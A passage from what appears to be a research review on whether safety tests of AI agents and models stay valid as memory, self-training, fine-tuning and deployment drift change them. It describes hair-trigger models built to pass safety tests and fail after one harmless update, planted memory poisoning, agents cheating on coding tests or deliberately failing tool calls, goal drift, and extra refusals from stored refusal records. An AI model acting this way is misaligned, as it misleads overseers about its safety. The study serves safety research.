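| Accuracy | 2 | 19.7% | 52.2% | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy | 3 | 22.3% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 52.9% |
| Accuracy | 4 | 26.8% | 52.2% | 44.6% | 52.2% |
| Accuracy | 5 | 25.5% | 50.3% | 49.0% | 45.2% |

Tool use fell sharply in all three Qwen models. The two trained versions started out more accurate than the untrained one, but after five easy problems they were less accurate.

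This looks more like a failure of competence than of alignment. The prompt told the agent to maximize its reward and charged 0.7 for using the tool but only 0.2 for reasoning without it. Using the tool therefore pays only if

(increase in the chance of a correct answer) × (reward for a correct answer) > 0.5

Han and colleagues give the reward for a hard problem as 5.0. At that reward, the tool needs to raise the chance of success by only 10 percentage points to be worth using. But their example prompt, which contains a hard problem, states a reward of 1.2. The tool would then have to add 42 points, and dropping it could be sensible. In either case, the agent was trying to do what the prompt asked and may have misjudged how much the tool would help.

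The result still matters for validation because a habit that training had strengthened largely disappeared after five easy problems, with no change in the weights. If the neglected tool had been a mandatory safety check, the same process would have made the agent unsafe. Liang and colleagues report something closer to that case, in which agents skipped checks that would have prevented serious harm.

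Han and colleagues also studied what they call collusion. Eight agents each decided whether to put money into a shared pool. If enough of them did, the contributors' money grew by 20%. Otherwise, it shrank by 20%. With a threshold of four contributors, the untrained Qwen3-8B model chose to contribute in 76.8% of decisions. Training it not to contribute reduced this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO.

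When the threshold was two or four, early successes encouraged more agents to contribute over three rounds, including those trained not to. When it was six or eight, early failures discouraged them, and contributions often fell close to zero. Experience could therefore strengthen or weaken the trained behavior, depending on whether early contributions succeeded.

"Collusion" is a misleading name for this behavior, because the example prompt describes an investment in a public pool, doesn't forbid it and mentions nobody it would harm. In a third experiment, agents in two opposing groups bargained over values such as a city's noise limit. Untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini strayed from their assigned side more often as the rounds went on, but a version trained with DPO kept its violations consistently low. The effects of training can evidently last as an agent gains experience, at least in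 some settings.

### Taking over another agent's history

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested how models respond when they inherit a history that another model wrote. An agent managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed it to favor the environment. The researchers measured its drift from the goal as

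drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*) ÷ *B*

where *S* is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, *M* the money in stocks that serve the competing one, and *B* the total budget. Drift is 0 if all the money serves the assigned goal and 1 if it all serves the other.

Under pressure alone, all the newer models stayed at zero drift for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations, and only the older GPT-4o-mini strayed. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually recognized the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered reliably.

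A harder version began with a temporary environmental goal and then required a switch back to profit. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini after a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell the old environmental stocks, even though the instructions covered the whole budget. This again makes competence and alignment hard to separate, because a model may understand the goal but not see everything it requires.

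Correcting an agent by rewriting its instructions can fail for the same reason. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue one goal for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of an agent's context) to give them the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

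The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered after taking over a drifted history there, though Qwen3-235B was the main exception. Drift in this setting meant moving toward treating the sickest first, which most people would consider better behavior, so the models' own values may have affected the results. Each experiment used only five or ten runs per model, and the main takeover test used a single history from GPT-4o-mini.

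### Forgetting and confusion

A safe agent also needs to remember the right things. If a user told it in January never to share a file, it must still find and apply that rule in June. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces *AgingBench*, a test of this kind of reliability. Forgetting a restriction could lead to harm, though *AgingBench* does not test whether agents cause harm.

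The main experiments simulate 50 sessions with a user, about 122,000 tokens in total. At ten checkpoints, the agent answers questions from its memory without changing the memory, much as in the protocol of Al-Tawaha and colleagues. The model's weights are fixed, and a program rather than a model checks each answer against a key. The table compares two of the ten memory systems, one where the model manages its own notes and one that stores every passage and retrieves those that resemble the question.

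| Memory system | Model | Facts missing from memory at the end | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-managed notes | GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 17 points | 50% |
| Self-managed notes | GPT-6-luna | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Self-managed notes | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | 3 points | 4% |
| Stored passages | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 37 points | 57% |
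| Stored passages | GPT-6-luna | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Stored passages | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 29 points | 56% |

With self-managed notes, the newer models lost very little. With stored passages, a newer model helped much less, because the search often failed to retrieve the right passage from many similar ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model improves only the parts of the process it carries out. A new model's good result with one memory system is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with another.

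Systems that retrieve passages lost almost no stored facts when the model was replaced partway through. One system that repeatedly rewrites its memory lost 64% of its stored facts after the replacement, compared with a run that kept the same model. Such a loss could easily go unnoticed, since most wrong answers in the benchmark looked complete. Agents also did worse when they had to use a fact in a task, such as writing an email to "my gym", than when someone asked for it directly.

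### Where memory did little harm, and what remains untested

Some experiments found little or no harm. Liang and colleagues tested agents on *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from legitimate repairs of outdated tests barely affected Claude Fable 5, although such notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. But after Fable 5 wrote notes about users who had been hurt by uncritical feedback, it claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes.

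*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes a test in which an outdated note contradicted a reliable tool. The note reduced the accuracy of a model with 0.6 billion parameters by 18 percentage points but had essentially no effect on models with 1.7 to 8 billion. Models as small as 1.7 billion parameters can therefore ignore a bad memory when a clearly better source is available. In many of the experiments that found harm, the agent had to work out for itself that a memory did not apply.

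A larger memory can make a bad entry less harmful. *MemPoison* (2026) studies deliberately planted memories. The rate at which they corrupted an agent's behavior fell by 11 to 25 percentage points when its history grew from 50 to 500 records. The rate was still 39–44% at 500 records, and accuracy on clean tasks fell slightly, probably because useful memories had also become harder to find.

An agent's safety also depends on what it stores. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that records of past refusals kept agents safer as they gained experience, but also reduced their success on harmless tasks, apparently because the agents refused too often. Switching memory off can also hurt performance. In *MemGuard* (2026), agents with memory gradually overtook those without it as they completed more tasks.

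Many of these studies compare an agent with memory to one without, so they give little evidence of what happens between the first month and the sixth. The experiments that vary the amount of memory mostly use artificial work. Language models wrote the medical and registrar messages, and a program assembled the sessions in *AgingBench*. The Enron emails are real, but no agent handled them as they arrived at the company.

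Several of the largest effects also depend on a language model's judgment of what is unsafe, and the human audit by Al-Tawaha and colleagues shows how inaccurate such judgments can be. Another limitation is that none of these experiments used the most capable models available in December 2026. Han and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on small models, Shao and colleagues used models from 2025, and Liang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tested newer ones.

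An operator with an agent in service could fill much of this gap by saving a copy of its memory each month, then running the same probes on the agent with each copy and with no memory. None of these studies tested an agent in real use this way. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that researchers have also rarely checked whether a repaired agent stays safe once it starts learning again.

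## Does passing a test predict behavior after the weights are updated?

Passing a test only weakly predicts behavior after the weights are updated. In many experiments, further training on harmless material made a model answer dangerous requests that it had refused when tested, and a better score before the training did not reliably mean a smaller drop after it. A mathematical result also shows that two models can give the same answer to every possible question and still behave very differently after the same small update. More black-box testing of the snapshots, which uses only inputs and outputs, cannot tell two such models apart.

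### Models that train themselves

Besides agents with memory, Shao and colleagues studied models that change their own weights through self-training. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. A program checks the solutions by running the code, and training rewards correct solutions and tasks the model can learn from. No one supplies data, and the tasks contain nothing explicitly harmful.

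The researchers ran this process for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Every 10 steps, they gave each model the 400 harmful requests in *HarmBench*, a standard safety test, and recorded the share of safe replies. That share fell gradually, so periodic tests are more likely to catch this decline in time than to catch the sudden collapse of the customer service agent with memory.

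Shao and colleagues also tested four finished models published by the Absolute-Zero developers. Their share of safe responses on *HarmBench* was 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points lower than that of the models they started from. The drop was far larger when the two coding models were asked to write malicious software. Their refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6% in the smaller model and from 32.5% to 5.0% in the larger.

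About a third of these four models' replies on *HarmBench* were unsafe even before self-training, so the decline might not carry over to models with thorough safety training. However, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, also found a decline in three small models that initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests. Under two self-training methods, their refusal rates fell 15–20 points within the first 200 steps and settled at around 70–75% after 500.

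The effect on safety can also vary by type of task. Shao and colleagues tested SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and chooses its training tasks based on its recent failures. After self-training, it completed 55.3% of risky test tasks unsafely, up from 39.5%. The share rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for tasks involving phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for tasks involving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out). A developer who re-tested only the CAPTCHA tasks would have concluded that the agent had become safer.

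One Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses fell from 64.0% to 59.5%, and a short round of safety training afterward raised it to 62.75%. Shao and colleagues describe this repair as incomplete, but the remaining gap is five of the 400 requests, too few to show that.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Most research on this question uses a simpler procedure, in which researchers fine-tune a model on a fixed set of harmless examples and then send it harmful requests. They call the share it answers harmfully the attack success rate, although the requests in most of these tests involve no trickery.

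In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on general instructions and answers. They either trained all the weights or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The table also gives each model's score on *MMLU*, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

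| Fine-tuning | Attack success rate | *MMLU* score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The model with the first big jump had also lost almost 14 points on *MMLU*, and after 5,000 examples the fully trained model was close to guessing. No competent developer would release either one. The last row is more worrying in practice because that model kept nearly all its general knowledge while answering almost half of the harmful requests. The LoRA run with 100 examples showed no sign of this, since it left the model looking slightly safer than before.

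In the same experiments, two models with the same perfect safety score behaved differently after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues gave two copies of Llama 3.1 extra safety training, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000. Both then had an attack success rate of 0%. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the rate was 85.7% for the first copy and 59.6% for the second. The first copy ended up worse than the original model did, even though the original had started at 6.2%.

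Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model can still recognize harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the late layers that turn this recognition into refusal. They replaced a fine-tuned model's final-layer activations at the start of its answer with those of the safe version, which restored 96.9% of the safe version's preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model computes its next word directly from the final layer's output, so the swap was almost bound to work.

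The ease of repair is better evidence that the models had not forgotten what a harmful request looks like. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. A model that had forgotten would presumably need more. A developer who notices the problem can therefore fix it with few examples. However, the models whose safety collapsed had also scored 0% before fine-tuning, so a score of 0% after the repair is no evidence that the next update will be safe.

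In *Safety Offset Learning*, however, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data made their models only modestly less safe. They argue that the loss of safety depends on whether training moves a model from refusing to complying. A harmless example can still teach a model to answer a request it would have refused, and under some conditions the model generalizes this to harmful requests. Screening training data only for harmful content would miss such examples.

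These experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, except for a brief test by Shao and colleagues on a 70-billion-parameter agent, which also became less safe. We don't yet know whether the much larger models now in wide use are equally fragile. The effect has also appeared outside refusal benchmarks, when Irregular's coding agent removed a learned refusal while retraining its model to fix a bug.

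### How much can better training methods prevent?

A neural network can lose an old skill while learning a new one, a long-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety as the old skill and tried several standard remedies. They gave Llama 2, an older model with 7 billion parameters, safety training on 10,000 examples. They then used LoRA to teach it mathematics, coding or sentiment analysis (judging whether a film review is positive).

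| Method | How it protects the old skill | Attack success rate after mathematics | After coding | After sentiment analysis | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 46.4% | 6.2% | 24.8% |
| EWC | Penalizes changes to weights that were important for safety | 44.8% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 23.8% |
| MagMax | Combines the weight changes from both rounds of training | 16.0% | 9.3% | 2.2% | 22.8% |
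| LwF | Keeps internal activations on the new data close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 4.3% | 2.1% | 20.4% |
| A-GEM | Removes any part of an update that conflicts with stored safety examples | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 22.6% |
| DER | Repeats stored safety examples and matches the safe model's outputs on them | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 22.0% |

Without protection, learning mathematics did about ten times as much damage as learning to classify reviews. The remedies that kept some safety examples worked best, and they needed only 250 such examples for the mathematics and sentiment tasks. DER also worked on two other small models, reducing the attack success rate after mathematics training from 83.7% to 7.1% and from 78.8% to 4.0%.

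DER's main drawback is that it makes the model refuse too many harmless requests. In a harder setting, where a tenth of the new training data was harmful, Alssum and colleagues found that models trained with DER refused 9–16% of harmless requests that merely looked dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. LwF models refused only 1–3%, but LwF's protection failed when the harmful share rose to a fifth, and the attack success rate reached 55.6%.

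DER preserves behavior that developers have thought to store examples of. In these experiments, both the stored examples and the tests were about refusals. Validation is also supposed to find problems nobody anticipated, such as a model that behaves well only under supervision, and developers have no obvious way to store examples of the right behavior for those.

Alssum and colleagues also studied only one round of training after the safety training, whereas a model that keeps learning goes through many. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on four harmless tasks in sequence: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. With ordinary fine-tuning, attacks succeeded an average of 36.7% of the time against Qwen2.5 and 44.2% against Llama 3.1 over the four stages.

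Bach and colleagues' remedy needs no stored safety examples. It relies on the gradient of each training example, which gives the direction and size of the change in the weights from training on that example. The gradient tends to be large when the model's answer is far from the one it is being trained to give. They found that examples with large gradients did the most damage to safety. Many of these were questions with very short answers, whereas the model usually wrote long ones.

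They therefore trained only on the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to the median size. This reduced the average attack success rate to 10.2% for Qwen2.5 and 18.3% for Llama 3.1. Training on a random 20% gave 31.1% and 31.9%. By that comparison, using fewer examples explains about a fifth of the improvement for Qwen2.5 and almost half for Llama 3.1.

EWC, the method that protects important weights, reduced Qwen2.5's rate to 17.4% but Llama 3.1's only to 40.2%. Penalizing outputs that differed from the original model's barely helped either model. So a developer cannot assume that a remedy tested on one model will work on another. The rates also varied widely between stages, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points for Llama 3.1 even with the best selection method, so a good result after the second task is weak evidence of a good result after the third.

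Liu and colleagues tried to protect safety from the inside. They identified a "safety circuit", a group of fewer than 2% of the model's internal features that seemed to cause refusals. During self-training, they penalized changes in how strongly these features responded and let the rest of the model change freely. They report that this preserved safety better than rewarding safe answers, with little loss of ability. They also prove a conditional bound:

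|average change in the probability of refusal| ≤ *C*√ε

Here ε is an upper limit on the penalty at the end of training, and *C* is a constant that depends on the model and the size of the circuit. The bound is useful only if *C* is small, and the proof assumes that the chosen features control refusals, which experiments would have to establish. The bound also applies to an average over harmful requests, so it would allow a complete failure on a few of them. Proving that a particular update preserves safety would require considerably more.

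### Why identical answers do not guarantee identical updates

These experiments don't show whether a better test of the snapshot could pick out the models that will stay safe. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no black-box test can do this for every model. The proof starts from two definitions.

Let *O* be a set of forbidden pairs (*x*, *y*), each consisting of a question *x* and an answer *y* that the model must not give. A model *f* with weights θ is statically aligned if

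*f*_θ(*x*) ≠ *y* for every pair (*x*, *y*) in *O*

Now let *V* be a set of training examples, which may be entirely harmless. One step of training on *V* changes the weights to

θ⁺ = θ − α∇*L*(θ; *V*)

where *L* is the loss (a measure of the model's error on *V*), ∇*L* is its gradient, and α is the step size. The model is robustly aligned with respect to *V* if it remains statically aligned after this step for every α ≥ 0. Since α can be zero, a robustly aligned model must also be statically aligned.

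The first theorem holds for any *O* and *V* that are not empty, subject to some technical conditions. The main ones are that the model makes some error on *V* and that the update affects its answer to the forbidden question. The theorem has two parts:

- Static alignment does not imply robust alignment. In symbols, *f*_θ(*x*) ≠ *y* for all (*x*, *y*) in *O* does not imply *f*_θ⁺(*x*) ≠ *y* for all (*x*, *y*) in *O*.
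- No black-box test can certify robust alignment, even if testers may ask unlimited questions.

A model with two weights shows why. Suppose it computes *f*(*x*) = *w*₂ · *w*₁ · *x* and trains on one example, *x* = 1 with the correct answer *y* = 1.1, using the loss ½(*f* − *y*)² and a step size of 0.1. Model A starts with *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 1, and Model B starts with *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0.1. Both products are 1, so before training the models give the same output for every *x*.

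| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) before the step | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Output *f*(1) before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for *w*₁, equal to (*f* − *y*) · *w*₂ | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Gradient for *w*₂, equal to (*f* − *y*) · *w*₁ | −0.1 | −1 |
| Weights after the step | (1.01, 1.01) | (10.001, 0.2) |
| Output *f*(1) after the step | about 1.02 | about 2.00 |

The update was meant to raise the output by 0.1. Model A's output rose by a fifth of that amount, while Model B's rose by ten times that amount. In Model B, the large *w*₁ gives *w*₂ a large gradient and then multiplies the resulting change in *w*₂ by ten. If outputs above 1.5 were forbidden, both models would pass every test before the update, but only Model A would pass afterward.

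The proof does the same with matrices. Bakman and colleagues take the last layer of a network and write it as two layers in a row, *f*(*x*) = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. They then choose an invertible matrix *A* and replace the weights with

*W*₁′ = *A*⁻¹*W*₁ and *W*₂′ = *W*₂*A*

The product is unchanged, because *A* and *A*⁻¹ cancel. But each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights, so *A* does affect what the network learns. After one step on *V*, the output for a question *x*₀ is

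*f*⁺(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*₀) − α(*x̄*ᵀ*x*₀)*W*₂*SW*₂ᵀ − α*x̄*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*S*⁻¹*W*₁*x*₀ + α²(*x̄*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂ᵀ)(*x̄*ᵀ*x*₀)

where *S* = *AA*ᵀ and *x̄* is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. Before the update, *S* has no effect on any output. Afterward it appears in two terms, and by choosing *S* one can make *f*⁺(*x*₀) equal to a forbidden answer. With only one unit between the two layers, as in the illustration, lopsided weights can only push the output further in the direction of the update. With two or more, *S* can push it either way and reach any value.

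The second theorem concerns how much bad behavior a model can hide. Let *H*(*f*) be the number of forbidden pairs that a model produces:

*H*(*f*) = |{(*x*, *y*) in *O* : *f*(*x*) = *y*}|

A statically aligned model has *H*(*f*_θ) = 0. By the theorem, *H*(*f*_θ⁺) can still be arbitrarily large after a single step on *V*, and it can grow linearly with the number of hidden parameters. Each forbidden answer adds one equation that the matrix must satisfy. A wider layer gives the matrix more entries, so it can satisfy more equations at once. Formally, steering *m* answers requires a layer with more than *m* + 1 units.

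Robust alignment is a strict requirement because it covers every step size. In the illustration, even Model A would reach an output of 2 with a step size of about 4.1. The impossibility result would still hold if the requirement covered only one step size, because the construction works for any step size chosen in advance.

Two other limits matter more. The formal proof assumes a squared loss and an update to only the last two layers, although Bakman and colleagues say the result extends to many other losses. The proof also shows only that a robust model can have a fragile counterpart with identical outputs, not how likely ordinary training is to produce one.

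### Can a real language model have a hair trigger?

Bakman and colleagues trained language models to pass safety tests and then fail them after a single training step on harmless examples. They measured the share of safe replies on *AdvBench*, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, before and after that step.

| Data used for the single step | Ordinary Llama 3.2 | Hair-trigger Llama 3.2 | Hair-trigger Mistral |
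|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.948 |
| General instructions the model was prepared for | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.044 |
| Other examples from the same collection | 0.973 | 0.094 | 0.232 |
| A different collection of instructions | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.080 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.853 |

Before the update, the ordinary and the hair-trigger Llama models scored about the same. After one training step on general instructions, the ordinary model was as safe as before, while the hair-trigger model answered more than 90% of the harmful requests. Models prepared to fail in other ways changed just as abruptly. One model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6% as it began to give false answers, and another revealed all the "private" facts about invented people that it had appeared not to have learned.

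The effect extended to instructions the models had not been prepared for, but it largely disappeared when the update used mathematics problems. It also vanished at the smallest step size tested, a tenth of the one in the table. At that size, the model trained to be fragile scored 0.54 on *AdvBench* before the update and 0.53 after it, so it failed the ordinary test and had no hidden trigger.

In theory, more lopsided weights can make up for a smaller step. In the illustration, a step size of 0.001 produces the same jump to about 2.00 if *w*₁ is 100 and *w*₂ is 0.01. The theorem would therefore still apply at the smallest step size, so the failure there shows a limit of this way of training language models, and perhaps of how lopsided a working model can become.

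Nobody has shown that a hair trigger arises in ordinary training, and Bakman and colleagues leave the question open. They suggest, though, that milder forms, in which a model goes wrong after many harmless updates, may occur naturally. The results of Guo and colleagues fit that description. The ordinary Llama model's stability after one step therefore doesn't show that it would stay stable through a normal fine-tuning run, which takes many steps.

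Someone could deliberately publish an open-weight model that passes every safety test but has dormant behavior that emerges when other people fine-tune it. Bakman and colleagues cite earlier work by Gloaguen and colleagues that studied this kind of attack. A company that fine-tunes only models it has trained itself has less reason to worry about sabotage, but ordinary fine-tuning can still make its models less safe.

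Unlike the models in the theorem, the hair-trigger language models in the experiments were not exact twins of the ordinary ones, so some question might have exposed them before the update. Bakman and colleagues reply that a dishonest developer could train a model to pass any fixed set of questions. Testers therefore have good reason to keep some questions secret and change them often. This makes such a model harder to build but cannot rule out an exact twin.

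To test the second theorem, the researchers counted how many random sequences a model could hide before an update and reveal after it. The maximum rose roughly in line with the size of the LoRA component they trained. The conference summary of *Hair-Trigger Alignment* concludes that larger models can hide more. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it varied the number of trainable weights added to one 3-billion-parameter model instead of comparing models of different sizes.

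### Which tests the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out certifying a model's future behavior from its present answers alone, but it doesn't rule out tests that examine the weights, because that is where the two models differ. Anyone who can read the weights in the illustration can see that 10 and 0.1 are far apart. Inspecting a language model is much harder because it has billions of weights and there is no agreed sign that a small update would sharply change its behavior.

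One way to use the weights without having to interpret them is to disturb them slightly and repeat the safety test. Bach and colleagues did this with a measure called VISAGE. It moves the weights by varying amounts α in random directions *d*, records the attack success rate *S*(α) each time, and averages the remaining safety margin:

VISAGE = average of [100% − *S*(α)]

A model with a high score has a wide "safety basin", meaning that its weights can move a fair distance before it starts to answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on examples with medium-sized gradients lowered its score from 67.7 to 59.3 but raised its attack success rate only from 3.2% to 4.9%. The attack success rate, which is the ordinary test, therefore showed almost no change in safety even though the basin had become noticeably narrower.

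This method would catch Model B. Adding 0.1 to both weights raises Model A's output to 1.21 and Model B's to 2.02. It might not catch a language model with a hidden trigger, because training moves the weights in particular directions, and a few random directions may not include those.

Testers can also copy the model, train the copy on data like what it will receive in deployment, and run the safety tests on the result. These can be black-box tests, since the theorem applies only to tests run before the update. One training step on the copy would be enough to distinguish Model A from Model B.

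The trial has to closely resemble the real update in both the kind of data and the amount of training. The hair-trigger Llama model would have passed a trial on mathematics problems, after which it still scored 0.923, but training on general instructions lowered its score to 0.085. In Guo and colleagues' LoRA experiments, a trial with 100 examples would likewise have missed the problem that appeared with 5,000.

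The most realistic trial is to test the real update before it reaches users. Shao and colleagues' checklist for deploying agents that modify themselves includes a safety test of every changed component before it goes live. Trial updates made in advance are most informative for a planned training run, where the developer already has the data, and least informative for models that learn from live use, such as Cursor's, because the data for their later updates does not exist yet.

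## How much does a claim about generalization weaken as a system drifts?

No test covers every situation a system will meet, so anyone who relies on a test also relies on a claim about generalization, namely that good behavior on the tested cases is evidence of good behavior on the untested ones. Deployment weakens this claim because both the cases and the system can change. If a developer knew the size of both changes, a short calculation would give the highest failure rate they could cause.

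### A bound on the failure rate

Suppose a system either fails a case or doesn't. Let P be the distribution of test cases and Q the distribution of cases in deployment. The snapshot is θ₀, and the deployed system after *i* updates is θᵢ. If a model's answers are partly random, the random draw counts as part of the case.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of cases *A*:

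TV(P, Q) = max over *A* of |P(*A*) − Q(*A*)|

Whenever θᵢ fails a deployed case, either θ₀ would have failed it too or the two systems behave differently on it. Therefore

Q(θᵢ fails) ≤ Q(θ₀ fails) + Q(θᵢ and θ₀ behave differently)

The cases that θ₀ fails are one particular set, and moving from P to Q can raise the probability of any set by at most TV(P, Q). Therefore

Q(θ₀ fails) ≤ P(θ₀ fails) + TV(P, Q)

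Combining the two lines gives the bound:

Q(θᵢ fails) ≤ P(θ₀ fails) + TV(P, Q) + Q(θᵢ and θ₀ behave differently)

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proves a similar bound for a fixed classifier, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and used on another's. The bound is looser because its distance is twice the total variation distance. Its last term covers changes in the right answer rather than changes in the system. A bound for a deployed agent may need that term as well, since a company can change its rules after the test.

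Suppose testers run the snapshot on 3,000 independent cases and it fails none. A system with failure rate *p* would pass them all with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate on such cases is below 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives about the same limit, and drug researchers use this shortcut for a side effect that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

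| Situation | Limit from testing | Shift in cases | Changed behavior | Guaranteed limit in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cases, same system | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Cases shift by 2% | 0.1% | 2% | 0% | 2.1% |
| System also behaves differently on 1% of cases | 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 3.1% |
| The same drift, but 30,000 tests without a failure | 0.01% | 2% | 1% | 3.01% |

For an agent that handles a million tasks a month, the guaranteed limit rises from 1,000 failures to 31,000. Testing the snapshot ten times as much barely lowers this limit, because almost all of it comes from drift. The 95% confidence applies only to the limit from testing, and the table treats the two kinds of drift as known.

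### How pessimistic is the bound?

The bound describes the worst case, and real systems often do better. Suppose 2% of a coding agent's tasks in deployment involve live databases, which never came up in testing. The bound allows for the agent failing all of them, so it guarantees only that the overall failure rate is at most 2.1%. If the agent fails 5% of them instead, its overall failure rate is about 0.2%.

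Sometimes, though, failures are concentrated in the cases that drift introduces. Composer, for example, deliberately made invalid tool calls specifically on tasks it was likely to fail. A capable model might also behave worse precisely on the tasks nobody can check. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike calls relying on generalization for such tasks a "leap of faith". He expects superhuman models to understand when people are taking it, which makes it a natural point for a model to act against them.

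Small changes can also add up. If each update changes behavior on 1% of cases, the bound allows for changed behavior on up to 10% of cases after ten updates. Composer can be updated every five hours, and at that rate the bound would reach 100% in about three weeks and guarantee nothing. Comparing each version directly with the original snapshot gives a better figure, because some changes may overlap or cancel out.

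The shift in cases is hard to measure, and 2% is a very small shift. Given equal numbers of test cases and deployed cases, the best possible classifier would label a fraction (1 + TV) ÷ 2 of them correctly, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. For a 2% shift, that is only 51%. A classifier that is right 90% of the time implies a distance of at least 80%. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, which suggests that the distance between today's tests and deployment is often far above 2%.

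If a classifier can't tell the two sets apart, that doesn't prove the distance is small, since a better classifier might succeed. Ben-David and colleagues note that finite samples don't allow an accurate estimate of this distance for arbitrary distributions. They also consider it needlessly strict, because it counts differences that don't affect a model's errors. Their alternative counts only differences that matter to classifiers of limited complexity, and researchers can estimate it without labeled data. This alternative suits a spam filter better than an agent that works for months, because a single case for the agent may be the entire history of a project.

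Changed behavior is easier to measure on short tasks, where an operator can run the snapshot and the current system on the same sample of live cases and count how often only one of them fails. On long tasks, the two systems soon make different choices, so they face different situations. If the operator can reliably recognize failures in a random sample of live cases, they can measure the current failure rate directly, without the bound.

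### When the agent shapes its own cases

The calculation so far treats Q as something outside the system, but an agent's actions help determine which cases it meets. Behdin and colleagues relate this to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the effect with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that results from putting θ to use. They judge a model by its performative risk:

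PR(θ) = average loss of θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

In the drift bound, Q then becomes D(θᵢ). An update can change both the system's behavior and the cases it will face. A developer cannot sample those cases before releasing θᵢ, because the available records come from earlier versions.

Suppose an agent fails 0.1% of tasks on code written by people, the only kind in its test, but 2% of tasks on code it wrote itself. After three months, 60% of its tasks involve its own code. Its failure rate is then 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.24%, about 12 times the tested rate, even if the agent hasn't changed. The bound would guarantee only that the failure rate is at most 60.1%. An agent with different habits would have written different code and would need a different test. Restoring the original snapshot would not lower the failure rate, since the code would still be there.

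Developers can respond by retraining on the new cases, but this changes the cases again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers optimize a model and its deployment shifts the distribution. The cycle can settle at a "performatively stable" model, which is already the best choice for the cases it brings about. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learning method will reach such stability, however deployment shifts the distribution, if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

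This result gives some reason to expect that repeated retraining won't necessarily drift forever, but the end point may still be unsafe because the loss covers only what developers chose to measure. For example, a recommender might become stable by making its users' tastes easier to predict, which few users would ask for.

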